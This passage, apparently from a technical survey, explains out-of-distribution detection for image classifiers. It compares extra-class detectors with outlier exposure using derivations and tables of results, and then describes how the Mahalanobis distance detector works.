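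A simpler rule, which needs no threshold, rejects an image whenever class K+1 has the highest probability. No fixed threshold on that probability gives the same results. With ten known classes, the rule rejects an image if the extra class has 10% and each known class has 9%, but accepts it if the extra class has 45% and a known class has 50%. The rule also allows only one trade-off between missed outliers and false alarms, set by how heavily the outliers counted in training, whereas a threshold can be adjusted after training to suit the application.

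*Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) scores each input by subtracting the largest known-class probability from the extra-class probability. With a threshold of zero, the classifier flags an input as an outlier when the extra class has the highest probability. Raising the threshold makes it flag fewer inputs, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

### From dustbin class to detector

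The extra class was first of interest as a way to improve classification. Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Universum Prescription*, mixed unlabelled pictures into the training of image classifiers and gave them the meaning "none of the above". In one version, the dustbin class, the network has an additional output with its own weights, exactly as in the DAC. In another, the background class, the extra logit is a constant, which they set to 0:

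$$p_{K+1} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Because the background class's logit is constant, the probabilities depend on the size of the known logits, whereas in an ordinary softmax they depend only on the differences between logits. For example, if the constant is 0 and there are ten known logits, nine of them 0 and one 5, the background class gets a probability of 0.6%. If all ten known logits drop by 5, that probability rises to 49%. Neal and colleagues used the same construction for their detector.

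The dustbin class, with pictures from Tiny Images as the unlabelled data, lowered the test error from 7.0% to 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.6% to 32.8% on CIFAR-100. The background class raised both errors. Zhang and LeCun suggest that the dustbin class did better because its own weights let it adapt to the unlabelled data. They tested only how well the classifiers recognised known classes, not how well they detected unfamiliar images.

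Mohseni and colleagues built a detector with several extra classes, five for CIFAR-10 and ten for CIFAR-100. They first trained the network on the known classes alone, then continued training on a mix of images from those classes and outliers. The outliers had no labels assigning them to particular extra classes, so the labels came from the network's predictions. If an outlier's most probable class was an extra class, that class became its label for the training step; otherwise, it received a random extra class as its label. The detector scored each image by summing its extra-class probabilities.

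Mohseni and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector had an AUROC of 99.2% on house numbers, 98.9% on LSUN scenes and 93.8% on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case. They credit part of the performance to having several extra classes, but their evidence is weak. When they varied the number of extra classes from 1 to 50 on CIFAR-10, AUROC changed little, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, with 1 to 100 extra classes, the standard deviation was 5.4 points, so the number can matter there.

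The DAC simplified this design to one extra class and a single round of ordinary training. It also used far fewer outliers. It used 100,000 pictures from Tiny Images, while Mohseni and colleagues used about 30% of the dataset's 80 million. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that the DAC outperformed most of the more complicated detectors they compared it with, and they presented it as a baseline for later work.

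### Generated outliers

If no suitable outliers are available, a generative model can make some from the ID data. These images should lie just outside the known classes, so that the extra class closely surrounds those classes.

Neal and colleagues trained an encoder E that turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a generator G that turns a code back into an image. They also trained an ordinary K-class classifier. To make an outlier, they started from the code of a real training image x and searched for a code z that minimises

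$$\lVert z - E(x)\rVert^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(G(z))}\Big)$$

where z_k(G(z)) is the classifier's logit for class k on the generated image. The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second is the loss of an outlier under a background class with logit 0, so reducing it lowers all the known logits. The result resembles the original but no longer clearly belongs to any known class. Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 such images, labelled them K+1 and trained a new classifier that started from the old one's weights.

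The test treated six classes of each dataset as known and the other four as unknown. AUROC rose from 88.6% with the maximum-softmax baseline to 91.0% on SVHN, and from 67.7% to 69.9% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gain is smaller than the standard deviation of about four points across the five random splits, and even the improved detector was far from reliable.

Vernekar and colleagues generated two kinds of outlier with a similar model, a conditional variational autoencoder. They assumed that images of a class lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images. For the first kind, they moved a training image a short distance at right angles to this surface. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels and their latent code had 8 numbers, which leaves 776 perpendicular directions. They therefore picked directions at random. For the second kind, they stayed on the surface but decoded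 images from codes at its edge, on an ellipsoid that encloses 95% of the training data.

Vernekar and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 98.7% with clothing images as in-distribution data and digits as out-of-distribution data. The AUROC was 93.8% when the digits 0 to 4 were known and 5 to 9 were unknown. All their experiments used small greyscale images, and they left tests on CIFAR for future work.

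An earlier paper by the same group, *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), shows why outliers near the boundary might be enough. The known classes were two round clusters of points in a plane, and the training outliers lay in a narrow band around them. The classifier still assigned the rest of a much larger test square to the extra class, including regions far from any training point. The paper doesn't prove that this always happens, and the generated outliers have to cover the whole boundary, which is hard to check in many dimensions.

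### An "others" class in every group

MOS (minimum others score) is another way to avoid using outside data. Huang and Li (2021) designed it for classifiers with many classes. They divided ImageNet's thousand classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and gave each group its own softmax and an extra class, "others".

For a training picture of a dog, the correct answer is the breed in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven groups. Each training image therefore serves as an outlier for the groups it does not belong to. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropies across all groups.

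A familiar image should get a low "others" probability in one group, its own, and a high one everywhere else. An OOD image should get a high one in every group. The score is therefore the smallest:

$$s(x) = \min_{g}\; p^{\,g}_{\text{others}}(x)$$

where g runs over the groups. If a dog gets 0.03 in the animal group and at least 0.95 in the others, its score is 0.03. If an unfamiliar image gets 0.7 in one group and more in the rest, its score is 0.7. An average would hardly separate them, because the dog also has seven high values. Huang and Li put a minus sign in front of the score, since they treat ID as the positive class.

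### Extra-class detectors in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work deals with long-tailed data, in which a few common classes supply most of the training images. Detectors trained on such data tend to mistake images from rare training classes for OOD. In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025) use the extra-class loss with an adjustable weight and threshold the extra-class probability, as the DAC does. They add two loss terms that push outliers away from the common and the rare classes in feature space, and select the outliers instead of drawing them at random.

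The full method had an average AUROC of 76.1% on a version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class has a hundred times as many images as the rarest. The maximum-softmax baseline reached 61.4% and the extra-class loss alone reached 73.9%, so most of the improvement came from the plain extra class and its outliers.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant diseases, also uses the basic design. It adds a sixth output to a five-class model and uses that output's probability as the outlier score. The training differs slightly because each output has its own yes-or-no loss instead of the shared cross-entropy.

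Other researchers now separate outlier detection from the classifier. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, train one part of their medical-image model only to tell familiar images from outliers. They argue that a combined model confuses rare images with unfamiliar ones. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, mix the features of different known classes to make artificial outliers and train a separate output layer on them, partly to protect the main classifier's accuracy.

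### What the extra class costs

Experiments with an extra class do not show a large or consistent loss of accuracy on the known classes:

| Experiment | Known classes | Accuracy without extra class | Accuracy with extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and LeCun | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Zhang and LeCun | CIFAR-100 | 62.4% | 67.2% |
| Neal and colleagues | Six classes of CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 82.1% |
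| Vernekar and colleagues | Clothing | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| Feng and colleagues, extra-class loss alone | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 41.1% | 39.9% |

The main drawback is that training requires outliers, either collected or generated. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* calls this "operationally demanding", because its extra class learns from labelled examples of the expected OOD images. The method also cannot be applied to a finished classifier without further training. Mohseni et al. and Neal et al. started from a trained K-class network, but *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* went back to general ImageNet weights because adding a class to the finished plant model disrupted its features.

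The extra class adds almost no computation at test time. One forward pass gives both the predicted class and the OOD score, and the final layer has only one more row of weights. ODIN and the standard Mahalanobis detector also compute a gradient with respect to the input image, which they use to alter the image slightly before scoring it. When Huang and Li timed the methods on 60,000 images, the maximum-softmax baseline took 3.1 minutes, MOS with its eight extra classes took 3.2, ODIN took 24, and the Mahalanobis detector took 145.

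## Is an extra class better than asking for uniform predictions?

Outlier exposure (OE), which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains on outliers without giving them a class of their own. It keeps the K-class classifier and trains it to give every known class the same probability on outliers. With ten classes, the target for each outlier is 10% per class. OE uses the same score as the maximum-softmax baseline. OE and the extra class can use the same outliers and differ only in how they label them.

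### The outlier exposure loss

For a classifier with K classes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Big]$$

The first term is the same as in the extra-class loss. The second term reaches its minimum, log K, when all K probabilities are equal. This second term comes from *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by the group that introduced the Mahalanobis detector. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and chose it on separate OOD validation data, so that the effect on classification accuracy was negligible.

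Suppose a network with three classes gives an outlier the logits 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The outlier loss is 1.41, and its minimum is log 3, or 1.10. With λ = 1, the derivative with respect to each logit is p_k − 1/K. Gradient descent therefore pushes the first logit down with strength 0.33 and the second and third up with strengths 0.09 and 0.24.

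A network with an extra class can learn to classify outliers correctly without making the known logits equal. If the logits for classes 1, 2 and 3 stay at 2, 1 and 0 and the extra logit rises to 8, the extra class has 99.6% of the probability and the loss is almost zero. The network can still represent the outlier as more like class 1 than class 3.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers for ten epochs with outliers from Tiny Images. Average AUROC over several OOD test sets rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. At the threshold that caught 95% of OOD images, the false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100.

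### What ideally trained models compute

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out what each method would compute if training succeeded perfectly. They assume that the network can produce the best output for each image separately. The version below gives ID images and outliers equal weight.

For an image x, let q be the probability that it is ID rather than a training outlier. Let r_k be the probability that it belongs to class k if it is ID, and let c be the largest of these K values. In the extra-class network, label k then occurs with probability q·r_k and label K+1 with probability 1 − q. Cross-entropy is smallest when the predictions match these probabilities:

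$$p_k = q\,r_k \quad (k = 1,\dots,K), \qquad p_{K+1} = 1 - q$$

The largest known-class probability is therefore qc.

In OE, each outlier has a label spread evenly over the K known classes. The expected loss at x is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(q\,r_k + \frac{1-q}{K}\Big)\log p_k$$

The terms in brackets add up to one, so the loss is smallest when each p_k equals its bracket. The largest output is

$$\max_k p_k = qc + \frac{1-q}{K} = \frac{1}{K} + q\Big(c - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

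The extra-class probability depends only on q, so it ranks images exactly as a binary discriminator between ID images and outliers would. OE's output also depends on c, which measures how clearly an image fits one of the known classes.

Two images in a ten-class problem show the difference. Image A probably belongs to one of the known classes, but it is hard to tell which. Image B looks much like one known class but has an even chance of being an outlier.

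| Quantity | Image A | Image B | More familiar image |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, probability of being ID | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| c, largest class probability if ID | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Extra-class probability, 1 − q | 0.10 | 0.50 | A |
| Largest known-class probability, qc | 0.45 | 0.45 | Tie |
| Largest OE probability, qc + (1 − q)/K | 0.46 | 0.50 | B |

The extra-class ranking is ideal for OOD images from the same source as the training outliers, but q can be misleading for images from other sources. Because c depends only on the labelled ID data, including it in a score makes the score less dependent on the choice of outliers.

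The weight λ doesn't affect the ideal extra-class ranking, but it can change OE's ranking because it replaces q with q/(q + λ(1 − q)) in the formula for OE's output. With λ = 2, OE's output falls to 0.43 for image A and 0.37 for image B, so OE also ranks A as more familiar.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which OE fails completely. The task is to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. Half of the training photographs show the side that differs between countries, half show the side common to all of them, and the training outliers are poker chips. With ten countries, the common side has q = 1 and c = 0.1, while a poker chip has q = 0. OE's largest output is 0.1 for both, so even a perfectly trained OE model cannot tell them apart. The extra-class probability separates them, at 0 for the coin and 1 for the chip, and so does the largest known-class probability,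 at 0.1 for the coin and 0 for the chip. Few real datasets contain so many familiar images that nobody could classify, but any ambiguous image can cause the same confusion to a lesser degree.

### What happened when both were trained alike

Real networks do not reach these ideal solutions, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained both kinds of model with the same architecture, schedule and data. Tiny Images was no longer available, so their main experiments used about nine million photographs from OpenImages as outliers. They tested OOD detection on house numbers, classrooms, two kinds of noise, pictures from Tiny Images and whichever CIFAR set the model was not trained on. They also tested the CIFAR-10 models on photographs of celebrities.

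The table gives AUROC in percent. The first three rows are means over five training runs, and the last is a single run.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10, all OOD sets | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100, all OOD sets | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 97.3 | 90.1 | 98.2 | 90.2 | 75.5 | 89.6 |
| Extra class, extra-class probability | 94.6 | 78.0 | 99.2 | 88.5 | 61.0 | 97.2 |
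| Extra class, largest known-class probability | 97.3 | 90.5 | 98.7 | 90.2 | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| No outliers, maximum softmax | 91.9 | 89.6 | 93.5 | 82.1 | 76.1 | 82.3 |

The extra-class probability was the best score on house numbers but by far the worst on near-OOD images, where it did worse than a classifier trained without outliers. The largest known-class probability from the same networks performed almost the same as OE on every test, so most of the difference between the methods came from the choice of score.

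The derivation suggests that the near-OOD gap arose because the model learned an extra class that separated CIFAR pictures from OpenImages pictures. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images, so a picture from the other CIFAR set probably looked more like the familiar data than like the outliers. When the researchers took the outliers from Tiny Images instead, the gap disappeared. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, OE and the extra-class probability both had an AUROC of 94.8%.

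The ranking also depends on the measure. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts. On CIFAR-100 with OpenImages outliers, this averaged 31.1% for the extra-class probability and 35.2% for OE, so the extra class did better on FPR95, while OE did better on AUROC. These averages don't show that each method did better on different test sets. The extra-class probability accepted 94% of CIFAR-10 images, against 83% for OE, but only 12% of house numbers, against 45%.

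They repeated the comparison on a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, using the rest of ImageNet as outliers. Over all five combinations of ID data and outliers, the average FPR95 was 19.3% for the extra-class probability, 19.5% for OE and 19.6% for the largest known-class probability. Without outliers it was 60.8%, so using outliers mattered far more than how the network labelled them. In the five-run experiments, the extra-class networks were only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than OE on both CIFAR sets.

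For OE, the weight λ made little difference on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 stayed between 14% and 16% for values from 0.1 to 2. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 52% at λ = 0.1 to 35% at λ = 1, mainly because the detector accepted fewer noise images and house numbers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained two binary discriminators that should in theory rank images just as the extra class does, but both did worse on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. One trained separately from the classifier had an AUROC of 58.6%, and one that shared the classifier's hidden layers had 68.3%, while the extra class reached 79.6% in a comparable run. Learning the known classes evidently gave the network features that also helped it recognise unfamiliar images.

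The researchers recommend the largest known-class probability as the safest score for unknown kinds of OOD input. It avoids the coin problem and depends less on the training outliers than the extra-class probability does. A user can therefore train with the extra class and use a different score afterwards.

### Overfitting to the training outliers

Lee and colleagues compared uniform targets with an extra class in an appendix to their 2017 paper and concluded that the extra class overfits. The appendix describes the ID data as SVHN (house numbers), but its table lists SVHN as the training outliers. The table's accuracy of about 80% also matches the paper's CIFAR-10 classifier rather than its SVHN classifier, which reached 94%. The figures below are therefore almost certainly for a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as its only outliers. "Caught" means the share of OOD images detected at the threshold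 that keeps 95% of ID images.

| OOD images | Caught, ordinary training | Caught, uniform targets | Caught, extra class | Detection accuracy, uniform targets | Detection accuracy, extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, also used in training | 13.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 51.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

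The appendix also gives AUROCs, but some are too low to be compatible with its AUPR values. For example, on Tiny ImageNet it gives the extra class an AUROC of 5.2% and an AUPR-in of 50.7%.

The extra class detected nearly all house numbers and no other OOD images. Uniform targets did worse on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN than ordinary training without outliers, so they were not a good alternative. House numbers are a very narrow sample of what a CIFAR-10 classifier might encounter, and neither method learned anything general from them. The comparison somewhat favoured uniform targets, because Lee and colleagues tuned the weight of their outlier term with images from the OOD datasets, while the extra-class loss had no such weight to tune.

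Bitterwolf and colleagues later found a smaller gap when they trained CIFAR classifiers with SVHN as the only outliers. Average AUROC on the other OOD sets was 83.6% for the extra-class probability and 88.4% for OE with CIFAR-10, and 66.6% and 78.9% with CIFAR-100. Both extra-class detectors detected SVHN's house numbers perfectly, but at the threshold that kept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted every image of uniform noise as familiar.

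These results support the objection to using the extra-class probability as a score. The objection to training with an extra class is weaker, because using the largest known-class probability from the same networks as the score gave average AUROCs of 89.6% and 77.4%, close to OE's.

### One region for every outlier

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) also object, in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, that an extra class forces all outliers into one region of feature space, even when they resemble different known classes. This is because the extra class has the highest logit only where its linear function in the final layer exceeds each of the K others, and such points always form a single convex region. A school bus and a penguin must both fall in that region, although one resembles a truck and the other a bird.

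"Reducing Network Agnostophobia" proposes a uniform-target loss that is the same as OE's with λ = 1. The loss lets outliers share features with known classes as long as those features are weak. If the final layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zeros gives every class a logit of zero, so the prediction is uniform. A second version, the Objectosphere loss, also pushes the feature vectors of outliers towards zero and those of known images above a minimum length.

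To visualize the problem, Dhamija and colleagues trained a network with only two features on handwritten digits, using handwritten Latin letters as outliers. They then tested it on Devanagari characters, which were not in the training data. With an extra class, most of these characters fell into the region for outliers, but many still overlapped with the digits, and the network gave some a high probability of being a digit. The Objectosphere loss separated the groups much more clearly.

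Uniform targets also restrict the features. A prediction is exactly uniform only if all K logits are equal, which imposes K − 1 linear conditions on the features. With two features and ten classes, usually only a single point satisfies these conditions. With 128 features and 100 classes, the conditions leave at most a few dozen dimensions free if they are independent. The region for an extra class keeps all the dimensions of the feature space. Real networks also have far more than two features, so they have more room to keep outliers away from the known classes.

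If confinement to one region were a serious problem, several extra classes should help, because each would have its own region. In tests by Mohseni and colleagues, the number of extra classes hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, though it may matter on CIFAR-100. OE and the largest known-class probability also give nearly equal results, which suggests that extra-class training does not damage the features much.

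### Confidence far from the training data

Vernekar and colleagues defend the extra class in their analysis of "confident classifiers", which are networks trained with uniform targets. They build on Hein and colleagues' proof that a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. Uniform targets on outliers near the data do not prevent this. Confidence would stay low at any distance only if at least two classes tied for the fastest-growing logit in every unbounded region of the input space, and training does not enforce such ties.

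With an extra class, the logits don't have to tie. If the extra class's logit grows fastest in all of these regions, the network still becomes extremely confident far from the data, but it predicts "outlier". The researchers could not prove that training leads to this result. Their evidence is the experiment with two clusters of points in a plane, where a network trained with a narrow band of outliers as the extra class also predicted that class in the distant regions.

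With the same narrow band of outliers, a network with uniform targets was highly confident about many distant points. When the outliers filled the whole test square, both methods worked and neither was clearly better.

Lee and colleagues had got better results with uniform targets in a similar experiment. They scattered 100 outliers over a smaller square around the data, and confidence stayed low throughout the larger square, probably because their outliers covered more of the plane than a narrow band does. The case for an extra class therefore depends on how much of the input space the outliers leave empty.

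Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not apply directly to images. They also say their argument gives no reason to prefer an extra class or uniform predictions when the outliers come from a large and varied collection. Experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues support this. With OpenImages outliers, OE accepted at most 0.1% of uniform noise and at most 0.1% of smoothed noise on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it accepted 0.1% of uniform noise and 5% of smoothed noise, while the extra-class probability accepted at most 0.1% of either.

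In the appendix by Lee and colleagues, the extra class did badly when the outliers were real photographs of house numbers. The explanation that Vernekar and colleagues suggest, that generated outliers did not follow the boundary of the known data, therefore does not fit. But house numbers leave most of the space around CIFAR-10 uncovered, so the result still contradicts the hope that an extra class will fill such gaps by itself.

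### Softer labels for outliers

A uniform target treats a school bus as equally unlike a truck and a cat. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that this discards useful information. Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure, replaces the uniform target with a flatter version of the network's own prediction. It divides the logits z by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying softmax:

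$$t = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

For an outlier with logits 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With T = 2, the target becomes 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which still favors the first class but less confidently. The size of the gradient on the highest logit falls from 0.33 under OE to 0.16. As T grows, the target approaches the uniform one.

The network learns T during training, within the range from 1 to 10. The loss for outliers has two parts:

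$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AOE}} = D\big(\text{softmax}(z/T),\, u\big) + D\big(\text{softmax}(z),\, \text{softmax}(z/T)\big)$$

Here u is the uniform distribution and D measures the difference between two distributions. The first part flattens the target, and the second moves the prediction towards it. A detector uses neither T nor the softened target after training, so AOE adds no computation at test time.

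Wan and colleagues support the method with a theorem that gives an upper limit for the gap between average ID and OOD scores, but this does not prove that softer targets widen the gap. Their comparison on OpenOOD v1.5 is better evidence, and it includes OCL, a detector that assigns outliers to an extra class. All values are AUROCs in percent, and the AOE column shows the version that learns T and the network together.

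| Known classes | OOD group | OE | Extra class (OCL) | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 96.0 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 88.3 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 81.4 | 83.7 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 84.5 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 88.2 | 89.8 | 89.2 |

The extra class had a higher AUROC than OE in five of the six comparisons, once by only 0.02 points. But its accuracy was lower on both CIFAR sets, by 0.8 and 0.9 points, and its FPR95 was higher on CIFAR-10. AOE improved on OE everywhere, though by only 0.02 points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100.

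The gains only partly fit the explanation. Keeping track of resemblance should help most with near-OOD images, but the largest improvement was on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. In that test, AOE's lead over OE shrank from 4.6 points with ResNet-18 to 0.8 with a larger Wide ResNet.

The extra class's hard label may waste the same information, because K+1 is identical for a school bus and an apron and doesn't indicate which known class an outlier resembles. Using hard labels does not seem harmful in itself. When Wan and colleagues gave outliers random known classes as hard labels, AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 88.5% for near-OOD and 83.6% for far-OOD images, no worse than with uniform targets. This is unsurprising, because random labels average out to a uniform target.

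With an extra class, the network can also rank "truck" above "cat" for a school bus, as long as the extra logit is higher than both, so this method may lose less information than OE. Wan and colleagues describe a way to add softened targets for the known classes to an extra-class detector, but their main experiments with combined methods cover only OE and three of its variants.

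## How does the Mahalanobis detector work?

Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis detector in 2018. It works with an ordinary trained classifier and doesn't require an extra class or uniform targets.

### Class means, one covariance matrix and a distance

Let f(x) be the features of image x. The detector computes the mean of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\big(f(x_i)-\mu_k\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_k\big)^{\top}$$

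Here N_k is the number of training images in class k, and N is the total. The covariance matrix describes how widely features spread around their class means in each direction. Sharing one matrix across all classes makes it possible to estimate from limited data. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so with 512 features, a separate matrix for each class could not be inverted.

The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

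$$M(x) = \max_k \; -\big(f(x)-\mu_k\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_k\big)$$

A high score means that the image looks familiar, so the detector flags images that score below the threshold.

Suppose the features are two numbers, a class has its mean at (0, 0), and the covariance matrix is diag(4, 0.25). The standard deviations are then 2 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is a²/4 + b²/0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16, because the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four.

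### The link to softmax

Lee and colleagues justify the distance by a connection between softmax and Gaussian distributions. Suppose that the features of each class k follow a Gaussian with mean μ_k and the shared covariance Σ, and that a share π_k of all images belongs to the class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k given features f is proportional to

$$\pi_k \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f + \mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k\Big)$$

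The first term in the exponent is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The result is a softmax over linear functions of f, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_k and constants −½μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k + log π_k, which is the form of a neural network's final layer. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the quadratic term would not cancel and the logits would not be linear.

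The argument doesn't work in reverse, so a trained softmax layer does not show that the features are Gaussian. Multiplying the density of every class by the same function of f, and rescaling, leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so many non-Gaussian distributions lead to the same softmax. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

As further support, they classified test images by the nearest class mean and got about the same accuracy as softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This shows that the class means are well separated, but it gives little information about the shape of each class.

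The cancelled term is also why the detector can flag an image that softmax classifies with near certainty. If the example had a second class of equal size, with its mean at (12, 0) and the same covariance, the Gaussian model would give the first class the same probability, more than 99.9999%, at (0, 0) and (0, 20), because the second coordinate adds the same amount to the squared distance from each mean. But the squared distance to the nearest mean is 0 at the first point and 1,600 at the second, so the detector can flag the second.

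### Two additions

The full detector of 2018 adds two steps to this score. The first changes the input image slightly before scoring it:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big)$$

The gradient shows whether increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the score. The detector then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score. To a first approximation, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. This step helps only if familiar images tend to have steeper gradients than unfamiliar ones, so that their scores rise more.

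The second addition uses several layers of the network. At the end of each block of layers, the detector averages every feature map over the image to get a single number, then computes class means, a covariance matrix and a score M_ℓ from these numbers. The final score is a weighted sum:

$$\sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, M_\ell(x)$$

Early layers respond to simple image properties, and in a CIFAR-10 network their scores often detected Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images better than scores from the final features did. The detector changes the input again for each layer, which requires a separate gradient each time and helps explain the long running time Huang and Li measured.

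Both additions have parameters to set. Lee and colleagues chose ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2, and found the weights α_ℓ with logistic regression trained to separate ID from OOD images. They tuned both on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset that they used for the test. The full detector was therefore fitted to the kind of outlier it had to find, whereas the plain score uses no OOD images. They also tuned the detector with adversarial images, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier, and this weakened detection in several tests.

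The table shows what each addition contributed for a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the OOD data. "Caught" is the share of SVHN images detected at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | Caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis with input change | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.45% | 98.37% |
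| Mahalanobis with both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

The plain distance clearly beat maximum softmax but detected far fewer images than ODIN, which reached 86.55% and was also tuned on OOD images. Either addition alone put the detector ahead of ODIN, so much of its performance came from the steps that used outliers.

### Why the distance works

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, argue that the usual explanation is wrong because the features of different classes can't share a covariance matrix. The final layer compares features with each class's weights mainly by their direction, so the features of different classes spread outwards from the origin in different directions, like spokes.

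To find out what the detector was using, they split the distance into separate directions. If λ_i is the variance of the features in direction i and y_i is how far an image lies from the class mean in that direction, then

$$\big(f-\mu\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f-\mu\big) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Each term in the squared distance is divided by the variance in its direction, so every direction contributes 1 on average when training images are measured from their own class means. With 512 features, the average squared distance is 512, and the nine directions with the most variance contribute only 9 of that total.

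Those nine directions held about 70% of the variance in a CIFAR-10 network. A simple classifier that used only the nine widest directions had an accuracy of 94.1%, the same as with all 512. Using only the other 503, it reached 20.5%, where guessing gives 10%. For detecting SVHN images, the narrow directions were the more useful ones:

| Plain score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 directions | 93.92% |
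| Mahalanobis, nine widest directions | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis, other 503 directions | 94.05% |
| Mahalanobis, one Gaussian for all classes | 93.92% |
| Euclidean distance | 89.33% |

The score in the fourth row ignores the class labels, using one overall mean and one overall covariance matrix, and still matches the original score. With both additions, the two versions had AUROCs of 99.10% and 99.14%. On this test, the detector evidently did not depend on how well an image fitted a particular class. It mostly picked up activity in directions where familiar images hardly vary and which the classifier hardly uses.

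If so, the distance and the softmax probabilities carry different information, and combining them should improve detection. When Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the version without class labels, AUROC for one CIFAR-100 network against SVHN rose from 97.4% to 99.0%, and results on most other tests also improved.

### Near-OOD images and the relative distance

The detector does worse on near-OOD images than on house numbers. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tested the plain distance on a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Its AUROC was 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for maximum softmax.

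The same split into directions showed why. CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger distances than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 widest directions, but about the same distances in all the others. There were so many other directions that their contribution to the total distance hid the difference. Narrow directions that help detect house numbers may therefore be useless for detecting a new kind of animal.

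The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, with overall mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

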